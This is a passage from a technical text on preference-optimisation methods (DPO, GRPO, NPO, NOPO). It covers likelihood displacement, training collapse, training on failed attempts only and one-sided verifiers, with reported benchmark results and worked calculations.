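In their most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge marked each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

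| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. Training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as it had pushed down "Never" in favour of "No", and some of the probability that refusals lost went to answers that complied. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals were not the cause. Labelling ties as wins also did harm in the earlier experiments with near-equal translations, but here the harm was unsafe behaviour.

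Later groups have also seen the chosen response's probability fall. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, observed it in a small Qwen model during training, and Yang and colleagues found it on held-out pairs. Their performance tests covered general requests and mathematics, so they do not show how often DPO weakens refusals.

Some reported cases don't fit Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the end of training with the start. *ACPO* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose implicit reward for chosen responses rose early in DPO and then fell to about +2, while the reward for rejected ones fell to −25. Since the reward for chosen responses was still positive, they were more likely than when training began.

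### When displacement is harmless

An open-ended request has many good answers. Supervised fine-tuning can make one wording unusually likely, so when its probability later falls, the lost probability may just move to paraphrases. Razin and colleagues note that DPO generally works well for instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

In mathematics, few of the possible responses are correct, so probability lost by a good response is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Still, a problem can have many valid derivations, so a fall in the probability of one doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. A developer has to sample new responses and grade them to find out.

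### Changing the loss

Most remedies make the loss depend on more than the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. Let r_c and r_r be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so that DPO's margin is r_c − r_r. The table shows each loss for the two outcomes in the earlier worked example that have the same DPO loss, again with β = 0.1. The added likelihood term is measured relative to its starting value, so every loss starts at 0.693.

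| Method | Change to the loss | Chosen −2, rejected −10 | Chosen +4, rejected −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Added likelihood term | Adds −α log π(y_c), with α = 1 | 2.371 | −3.629 |
| DPO-Positive | Subtracts λ · max(0, −r_c) from the margin, with λ = 5 | 0.798 | 0.371 |
| Bounded-DPO | Averages the policy's probability for y_r with the reference model's | 0.761 | 0.486 |
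| DPO-Shift | Multiplies r_r by f = 0.95 | 0.387 | 0.377 |

The added likelihood term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. It separates the two outcomes most clearly but can dominate training. DPO's own upward push starts with a weight of 0.05 and then shrinks, while the added push stays at α. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with α = 1, the chosen responses' probabilities approached 100%, and the policy moved far from the reference model. That run repeated 1% of UltraFeedback 100 times, which makes memorisation easy. In their analysis of the loss, setting α to 0.1 or below led to much the same problem as in plain DPO.

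DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Once the chosen response is back at that level, training can still minimise the loss just by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero. In a small artificial task, Cho and colleagues found that, for one prompt, the method kept the chosen response's probability from falling but did not raise it meaningfully.

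Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues' own method, limits how much training can gain by pushing the rejected response down. With equal weights, the average in the table can never fall below half the reference model's probability for that response. Even reducing the trained model's probability for it to zero adds only 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07, to the margin, so any further improvement must come from the chosen response. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response can't lose more than half its starting probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

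They compared the methods on instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| Added likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but each score comes from a single run, and its lead over the next best method was less than a point. The other two remedies each did worse than plain DPO on one of the tests.

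DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term by multiplying it by a constant f slightly below 1. This small difference between the two losses in the table affects every update. With f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so these probabilities were about 0.22 and 0.05. However, the margin between chosen and rejected responses is smaller, and with a low f the model ranks fewer pairs correctly. When f was raised to 1.05, which strengthens the rejected term, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

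The effect on quality is much less clear. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades responses, Llama 3 8B trained with DPO scored 6.51. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of DPO-Shift, including some that changed f during training. With Llama, seven of them did better than DPO, and the best scored 6.74. With Qwen 2 7B, only three did better. Choosing the best of 16 after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit. With f fixed at 0.95, Llama scored 6.44, slightly below DPO, so making the chosen responses more likely doesn't guarantee better answers.

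A gate can weaken the downward push only where it is likely to cause squeezing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues multiply r_r by

w = σ( (average log-probability per token of the rejected response − floor) / τ )

The floor sets what counts as unlikely, and τ sets how gradually the gate closes. With a floor of −2 and τ = 1, the penalised token gets a weight of 0.79 in the first four-token case, where its probability is 0.50, and 0.13 in the second, where its probability is 0.02. On MMMU, a test of questions with images, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.6 with this method and 71.1 with DPO, averaged over five runs. The method also changes the preceding fine-tuning stage and the source of the rejected responses, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues report that when they removed parts in turn, the results suggested the gate was the main cause of the gain.

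*BPO* (2025) uses a stricter rule, replacing the difference between the two rewards with the smaller of r_c and a constant times −r_r. If the constant is 1, these are −0.2 and 1.0 in the outcome where the chosen response fell by 2 and the rejected one by 10. The smaller is −0.2, which depends only on the chosen response, so the next update only pushes that response up.

Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties f(t), where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. To resist displacement, f must not reach its minimum below t = 1. DPO's penalty corresponds to t ln t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so it fails this condition. The paper introduces SquaredPO, a loss that meets the condition. SquaredPO reduced displacement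 and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main evaluation used one model and one dataset. The proof shows that the condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

### Filtering the data instead

Razin and colleagues removed the pairs most likely to cause displacement, without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

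The main drawback of filtering is that it discards data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score highest, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. A developer whose responses are already labelled as refusals or non-refusals can therefore look for these pairs directly. DPO also worked on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models, which suggests that collecting pairs with more distinct responses can replace filtering.

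Discarding difficult pairs may not always be necessary. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces MixDPO, which keeps these pairs and trains on the data as a curriculum. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, the paper reports better results than DPO-Positive or an added likelihood term. That experiment tested general alignment, where displacement is more often harmless, so it doesn't show that the near-identical refusals would be safe to keep.

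### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO samples from the current policy, so it rarely penalises responses the model is unlikely to write. That should reduce squeezing, but right and wrong attempts at the same problem can still be very similar. Deng, Ren and colleagues looked for cases in which correct attempts became less likely or barely more likely after training, which they call lazy likelihood displacement (*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, 2025).

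Researchers sampled eight attempts per mathematics problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong attempts. For each problem, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct attempts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this log-probability fell on many problems. Removing the penalties on wrong attempts usually made it rise much more, sometimes several times as much.

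In the worst-affected problems, the wrong attempts were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. In the wrong attempt, the model listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct list along with the mistake. In another case, the answer was right but in the wrong format, so part of the harm came from the grader.

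The penalties still improved the model, even though they held back its correct attempts in training. A Qwen model trained only on its correct attempts, with no penalties, averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO.

Deng, Ren and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty only on selected tokens. They compare the hidden embedding of each token in a wrong attempt with those in the correct attempts and add up the similarities, giving more weight to positions where the model's prediction errors are similar. A high total means that penalising the token would probably make the correct attempts less likely too. In the single-update test, sparing these tokens helped the correct attempts on every problem, and helped more than sparing the same number of tokens at random.

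In full training, the method raised average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO in five comparisons. Most of these gains are weak evidence. The largest came almost entirely from one competition set, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Each question on that set is worth 2.5 points, so the rise amounts to five questions.

### The collapse of search agents

Displacement seems to do more damage in agents that use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen models to write search queries, read the retrieved passages and answer questions. With ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward fell to zero.

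In one run examined in detail, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood slowly declined, although the reward was still rising and the gradients looked stable. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training failed. Late in the run, a single update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions tested.

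An agent usually starts with a search query, and a good query can still be followed by a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct attempt. GRPO penalised those queries along with the rest of the attempt. The retrieved passages also made the model less confident in what it wrote next, because they were unlike its own text. Deng, Li and colleagues argue that these effects reinforce each other. As responses become less likely, penalties on the wrong ones have more influence and make the correct ones even less likely.

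Their remedy adds a penalty when an action in a response with an average or better reward becomes less likely than it was when the responses were sampled. The penalty is the sum of the falls in log-probability among the action's tokens, leaving out any tokens that became more likely. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 training remained stable.

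| Model | GRPO | GRPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

Each score is the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets. The GRPO figures come from earlier work and use the best checkpoint before collapse, so the new method isn't compared with a collapsed model that scores zero. Part of the gain may still come from the new method's ability to train for longer. The first model usually searched only once. It reached 44.0% when the penalty was weaker on the tokens of the final answer.

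The penalty's success is evidence, but not proof, that falling likelihood helps cause the collapse. The penalty also limits how far each update can move the policy, which could stabilise training whatever the cause. Other researchers have blamed the collapse on differences between the software that samples responses and the software that trains the model on them.

### What to log during training

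A rising margin or reward can hide all of these problems. A developer should save a fixed set of held-out prompts and responses before training and record the following at regular intervals:

- The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, separately, as changes from the start of training. Per-token averages make responses of different lengths comparable.
- The quality of newly sampled responses, such as accuracy or the refusal rate. This is the only measure here that can tell harmless displacement from harmful.
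- The responses that gain probability. With one-token answers, the developer can list the tokens that rose most. With longer ones, reading samples from before and after training serves the same purpose.
- The average log-probability per token of the rejected responses. If it is already very low, further penalties mostly risk squeezing.
- The KL divergence from the reference model, which can reveal an added likelihood term that has taken over.
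- In GRPO, the log-probability of correct attempts before and after an update, and the share of problems on which it falls. For agents, these figures should cover each turn separately, because the first query can deteriorate before later actions do.
- Token entropy and the size of the gradient. In the search agents, entropy rose slowly and then surged before collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed.

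In the detailed search run, the likelihood of correct responses fell for about 60 steps before the gradients surged. A developer who watches for reward and likelihood moving in opposite directions can therefore stop or adjust training well before a problem appears in the reward.

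## Training on failures alone

The methods described so far make one response less likely and another more likely, either within a preference pair or across a group of attempts. Sometimes a developer has only bad examples, such as passages a model must stop reproducing, answers that users have complained about, or programs that failed a test too weak to show that the passing ones are correct. Training can easily make such outputs less likely, but the data doesn't show what the model should write instead, so the result depends on which other outputs become more likely.

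### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty for each unwanted token c:

loss = −log p(correct next token) − α · Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

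The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss. The second is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by α, which shrinks to zero as the probability of the unwanted tokens does. In the simplest version, the unwanted tokens are all those in the preceding text except the correct next token. In a second version, the model writes a continuation, and the loss penalises any token in a repeated sequence. This version mixes the penalties equally with ordinary training and needed fewer than 1,500 updates.

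With α = 1 and one unwanted token, the logits of tokens that are neither correct nor unwanted rise only if the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5. If that probability is 0.6, each of these logits rises by half of its own token's probability. If it is 0.2, each falls by three quarters of its own token's probability, because the push towards the correct token then outweighs the penalty.

The method reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting text, and human judges preferred its output to text from two popular methods that only change how tokens are picked. However, every version also trained on good text, so the results don't show what the penalty would do alone.

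Penalising a whole response is harder than penalising a repeated word, because most tokens in a bad response are fine. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, compare two sentences that are identical except that the first ends with "today" and the second with "yesterday". Penalising the second sentence also penalises the words it shares with the first. Tuan and Wang calculate that the unlikelihood gradient can explode when the model gives such a shared token a probability close to 1, and suggest that this is why models trained with unlikelihood easily lose fluency.

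The explosion appears when the gradient is taken with respect to the token's probability. With respect to the token's logit, the downward push from the penalty is p, the token's current probability, so it can't exceed 1 when the penalty has a weight of 1. The push is still largest for the tokens the model is most sure of, and in a fluent sentence many of those are ordinary grammar. The model could therefore plausibly lose fluency even without an explosion.

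### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Gradient ascent leaves out the good text and runs supervised fine-tuning in reverse, minimising

loss = average of log π(y | x) over the bad responses

Developers have mostly used training on failures alone for unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested the approach on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

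The benchmark scores model utility and forget quality. Model utility covers the model's remaining knowledge and abilities. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though it shows only that the test found no clear difference between the two models.

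Under gradient ascent, utility soon dropped to zero. Forget quality improved briefly, then also dropped, and the model wrote gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can prevent it, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

When a model trains only on failures, the loss has no minimum, because log π, the log-probability of a wrong response, has no lower bound. The gradient on a penalised token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. Training therefore pushes hardest on responses the model has already stopped producing, and the side effects on its other outputs accumulate.

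### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a remedy. They took the DPO loss and removed the term for the chosen response:

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

Let Δ be the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of 2σ(βΔ). The table gives this weight for β = 0.1.

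| Δ | Average change in token probability, 200-token response | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | +11% | 1.76 |
| 0 | None | 1.00 |
| −20 | −10% | 0.24 |
| −50 | −22% | 0.01 |

NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent, then gives a response less weight as it becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Because Δ, the log of the ratio between those two probabilities, is a sum over tokens, the weight falls sooner for long responses. A 20-token answer reaches Δ = −20 only when its tokens have lost 63% of their probability on average, while a longer answer needs a smaller loss per token. A smaller β delays the fall in weight, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

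The weight never reaches zero, so NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. For logistic regression, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

On the 5% task, only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with a retain loss did so while largely preserving utility. The retain loss is ordinary supervised training on good examples, drawn from the data the model should keep. Giving it more weight improved utility and, up to a point, forgetting as well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. With a heavily weighted retain loss, the method could forget even 90% of the authors.

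Another option is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024 for data in which each response is labelled good or bad individually, without being paired with another. Many products collect such feedback as a thumbs up or down. KTO compares each response's Δ with a reference point z, an estimate of the average Δ over the policy's own responses. A good response has the value σ(β(Δ − z)) and a bad one has the value σ(β(z − Δ)), and training raises these values. If one label is much rarer, weighting the two labels differently can compensate.

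KTO's push on a bad response is strongest when Δ is near z and weakens as Δ moves away from z in either direction. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, a bad response at Δ = +50 gets under 3% of the maximum push, whereas NPO gives it a weight of almost 2. This makes KTO less sensitive to a few wrong labels, but it may also do too little to correct the responses that most need it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues included KTO in their TOFU tests, and it did not reach the 0.05 threshold on the 5% or 10% tasks. Those tests measure unlearning, whereas KTO is intended for mixed feedback, so they are weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use.

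### Learning from the policy's own wrong answers

In unlearning, the bad responses are fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues instead had the policy generate new responses throughout training. They trained a separate model on each half of the objective described earlier, one with positive reinforcement on only the correct attempts and the other with negative reinforcement on only the wrong ones.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with eight attempts per problem, and ran PPO and GRPO for comparison. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. The method in the last row gives correct attempts a tenth of their usual weight and wrong attempts full weight.

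| | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@16 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct attempts at one tenth | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

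Training only on wrong attempts raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did. Training only on correct attempts also raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, so the model now failed all 256 tries on some problems it had previously solved at least once.

Zhu and colleagues say that negative reinforcement improves results at every k, but at k = 256 on MATH it only matched the untrained model. There, it preserved the range of problems the model could solve without extending it. The apparent extension on AIME is two questions out of 30.

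Entropy on the test set followed the same pattern. It stayed close to its starting level when the model trained only on wrong attempts, fell quickly when it trained only on correct ones, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the PPO and GRPO runs included a small KL penalty.

The results for Qwen3-4B look even better, but need more careful interpretation. Before any training, the model scored 94.5% on MATH at pass@1 with thinking on. Zhu and colleagues knew it had this ability, so they trained and tested it with thinking off to see which objective would make the model draw on it. The model scored 94.0% after negative reinforcement and 93.9% after GRPO, while positive reinforcement did not bring the ability out. The 94.0% therefore shows that penalties can help a model use an ability it already has, much as some of the gains from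 self-distillation came from carrying thinking-mode ability over to direct responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

With unlimited samples from the current policy, training only on correct answers and training only on wrong ones would produce the same update, for the same reason that scoring wrong answers 0 or −1 doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. The differences in the table must therefore come from the practical details of training, mainly the small number of attempts.

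When the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, positive reinforcement raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of every other output, including correct solutions that were not sampled. The reinforced solutions are then more likely to appear in the next batch and be reinforced again. Negative reinforcement lowers the probability of the sampled mistakes and raises that of the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are.

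Penalising unlikely text caused problems for gradient ascent, and using the policy's own attempts also limits this harm. The table compares the average downward push on the logit of a token that always leads to a wrong answer.

| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent on fixed data | Policy's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
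| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last column is p(1 − p) because the policy writes the token with probability p, and the push is 1 − p when it does. This product is small when p is near 0 or 1, so training changes little of the grammar the model is sure of or the text it hardly ever writes. Once the policy stops making a mistake, training stops penalising it. Zhu and colleagues think these properties protect what the model learned in pre-training.

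The protection holds only on average. A long attempt contains some unlikely tokens, and each of those still gets nearly the full push. The four-token calculation in the previous section showed that penalising an unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in full training. Stronger penalties on the least likely fifth of the tokens in wrong attempts reduced entropy, while stronger penalties on the most likely fifth raised it.

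Penalising wrong answers sampled from the model can't help if its alternatives are also bad. If a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives one common wrong answer 60% of the time, penalising the wrong answer mostly makes the right one more likely. If the 30% belongs to a second wrong answer instead, the first round of penalties mostly makes that answer more common. Later rounds penalise it in turn, and the probability spreads to outputs that were unlikely from the start, most of which will be neither correct nor sensible.

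### Later tests on other models

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and that performance declined noticeably when they trained only on wrong answers for hundreds of steps. Performance did not decline this way when they kept a tenth of the positive reward.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models, a different set of mathematics problems and 300 training steps. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that trains on both kinds of attempt.

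- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in the original study, improved with either half alone, but improved more with both. Negative reinforcement matched DAPO at pass@32 and did not beat it.
- A DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions got worse with either half alone. It improved steadily only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with wrong attempts only, and eventually produced garbled characters. With correct attempts only, it learned to guess the answer without reasoning.

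Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to repeated penalties, which kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common enough to appear. This explanation is broadly consistent with the calculation above.

These results do not flatly contradict the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues had reported a decline, and 300 training steps is long enough for it to appear. Tang and colleagues also made 16 updates on each batch of attempts, compared with four in the original study, so more of their penalties applied to text generated by an outdated version of the model. Neither study tested how much these settings matter.

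Tang and colleagues also measured the share of word sequences in each attempt that had never appeared earlier in training. The share was highest with negative reinforcement, which they interpret as the model discovering new reasoning. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so this measure can't distinguish useful exploration from deteriorating output.

Their results are more favourable to giving wrong attempts extra weight while keeping some reward for correct ones. On all three models, the one-tenth weighting averaged 2.0 to 2.8 points more than GRPO across five benchmarks. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best ratio of positive to negative weight was one half, so the ideal balance probably varies. Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, beat GRPO by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points. Early in training, it strengthens the penalty on likely tokens in wrong attempts and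 the reward for unlikely tokens in correct ones, then gradually returns to normal weights.

### Verifiers that can only reject

The reason given so far for ignoring correct attempts is that rewarding them reduces variety. Another reason applies when the grader can't recognise a correct attempt. A program that fails a sound test has a bug, but one that passes its tests may still have bugs they don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The answer matchers described earlier have the opposite problem, because their acceptances are reliable but they can reject correct answers.

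Xu, He and colleagues measured the errors of five such checks on attempts by Qwen3-4B. Three run the few public tests that come with programming problems. One checks that a logic puzzle solution has the right format and uses allowed values, but doesn't test it against the clues. In the fifth, the model looks for mistakes in its own solutions to olympiad problems.

| Check | Rejected attempts that are wrong | Accepted attempts that are wrong | Wrong attempts that the check rejects |
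|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Public tests, LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Puzzle constraints, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Model's own review, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100% figures follow from how the researchers defined a correct attempt. For programs, the final grade came from a full set of tests that included the public ones, so any program that failed a public test counted as wrong. However, the audit of SWE-Gym described earlier found that real tests often reject correct fixes, so it makes sense to check that rejections are reliable before using this method.

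### NOPO

Xu, He and colleagues' method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), applies the NPO loss to the rejected attempts in each group and never directly raises an accepted one. It multiplies the loss by

weight = accepted attempts in the group / all attempts in the group

If the check rejects all 16 attempts at a problem, their weight is 0 and they have no effect. If it rejects 12, each gets a weight of 4/16, for a total of 3. If it rejects 4, each gets 12/16, and the total is again 3. Without the weight, the totals would be 16, 12 and 4, so the hardest problems would dominate training.

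Xu, He and colleagues reason that when some attempts pass, the policy can already produce a good alternative, so the probability taken from wrong attempts can shift to it. The weight equals the group's mean reward, which is also the size of the downward push that GRPO gives a wrong attempt before dividing by the standard deviation. NOPO thus keeps GRPO's push against wrong attempts, drops its push toward correct ones, and adds NPO's easing.

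The table compares it with other methods, which all used the same imperfect checks in training. The first two columns show pass@16 averaged over the five benchmarks, and the others show results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests.

| | Average pass@16, 4B | Average pass@16, 8B | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.85% | 44.94% | 25.04% | 51.05% |
| GRPO | 48.93% | 48.27% | 37.23% | 48.54% |
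| Correct attempts at one tenth | 50.69% | 48.84% | 22.39% | 63.60% |
| NOPO | 52.86% | 52.13% | 26.87% | 66.95% |

NOPO has the best averages, but its advantage depends on allowing many attempts. With only one attempt, GRPO was more than 10 points ahead on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was 25.33%, slightly below the untrained model's 26.03%, while GRPO reached 29.40%. NOPO would suit a developer who can sample many programs and has a good way to choose among them. A user who asks for one program would be better off with GRPO, even though its rewards were less trustworthy.

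The main results were also measured on the training problems, though training never had access to the full tests or reference answers. The transfer results are more convincing. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.49% at pass@16 on three other sets of programming problems, compared with 23.66% for the untrained model and 23.30% for GRPO. Entropy could still become unstable during long training, and in those cases Xu, He and colleagues used the last checkpoint from before this happened.

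NOPO needs a check that catches a good share of the mistakes. On OlympiadBench, where the models' own review caught only about one in ten wrong attempts, NOPO scored 0.89 points higher than GRPO with the 4B model and 0.45 points lower with the 8B model.

Training on failures alone does not directly reward false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the check. It can still make them more likely, because probability taken from rejected attempts can go to any program the check accepts. On CodeContests, however, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO, while it rose with GRPO.

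An ablation tested the group weight. Qwen3-4B trained on TACO scored 19.52% at pass@16 with NOPO, 17.82% with plain NPO and 18.39% with ordinary negative reinforcement. On three unseen sets, the averages were 41.44%, 38.53% and 38.67%, respectively. Two other versions of the weight, which also ignore groups without an accepted attempt, scored between plain NPO and NOPO on the unseen sets.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proves that penalising all-wrong groups helps on average, but leaving them out seems to have worked better in these much noisier runs. The ablation can't establish which is better, because NOPO also changes the weight of every mixed group.

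### From wrong answers to harmful ones

Developers also want to use penalties for alignment goals such as harmlessness, where pointing out a bad response is often easier than writing an ideal one. Graders of harm can also be more reliable when they reject a response than when they accept one. A response that gives working instructions for a weapon is clearly harmful, but a harmful response can pass a filter by avoiding the phrases it detects.

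The mathematics and programming results transfer only if the model already has a good response among its likely alternatives. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one set of instructions 60% of the time, a paraphrase 35% of the time, and a refusal 5% of the time. If each response is a single token, one training step of size 1 against the first lowers its probability to 42%, but raises the paraphrase to 52% and refusals only to 5.5%. The model still gives dangerous instructions about 94% of the time. If refusals had started at 35% and the paraphrase at 5%, the same step would have raised refusals to 52%.

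Training could penalise the paraphrase too once it appeared in new samples. After enough rounds, the policy would mostly write whatever the grader doesn't flag. This might be a helpful refusal, but it might also be a blanket refusal of anything similar, a vague reply, or harmful advice in unfamiliar wording. In mathematics, the grader compares the final answer with a fixed target, so a wrong answer is still marked wrong when reworded, whereas a harm filter may miss reworded harmful advice.

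TOFU gives an example of a bad alternative. After NPO with a retain loss, the model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with false details. This is a success by the benchmark's standards, because a model that had never seen the authors would do the same. For a question about drug doses, a confident false answer could be worse than the one it replaced. Methods that trained the model to say "I don't know" had the opposite fault, because the model began to say it in response to commonsense questions too.

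Direct tests of negative-only training are harder to find for harmlessness than for mathematics. Welleck and colleagues mention that He and Glass used a related penalty in 2019 to prevent malicious and generic replies in dialogue models. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues used pairs of responses, but it shows the same danger. Training the models to lower the probability of one refusal in favour of another led them to comply more often.

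In *Negating Negatives* (2024), Duan and colleagues asked whether human labels on harmful responses alone could align a model. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), contrasts those responses with others that the model generates itself. They report that it led to less harmful output than the methods they compared it with. Because the model's own responses help prevent collapse during training, the result is better evidence for alignment from negative labels than for using negative gradients alone.

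Before training, a developer can sample a few hundred responses to the dangerous prompts and read those that the grader accepts. If most are good, penalising the rejected ones may be enough. If most are evasive, or harmful in ways the grader missed, the developer should add some good responses to the training data, even if only at a low weight. After training, the developer can test the model on similar but harmless prompts to see whether it has learned to avoid harmful responses or is avoiding the whole subject.

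## Using parts of a failed attempt: the first error and its correction

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and makes its first mistake at step seven. GRPO gives all ten steps the same negative advantage, including the six correct ones, and DPO pushes down the probability of all ten if the solution is the rejected response. In the earlier odd-primes problem, GRPO penalised a correct list of primes along with the omission of 29 from the final set. A developer who can locate the mistake can apply the penalty there, or can show the model the failed attempt and train it on the correction.

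### Finding the step that went wrong

A verifier that checks only the final answer can't locate the error, but repeated sampling can. The software cuts the attempt off after each step, has the model finish the solution many times from that point, and records how often it reaches the right answer. This success rate estimates Q, the chance of success given the steps so far. A step's advantage A is the change it makes to that chance:

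A = Q after the step − Q before the step

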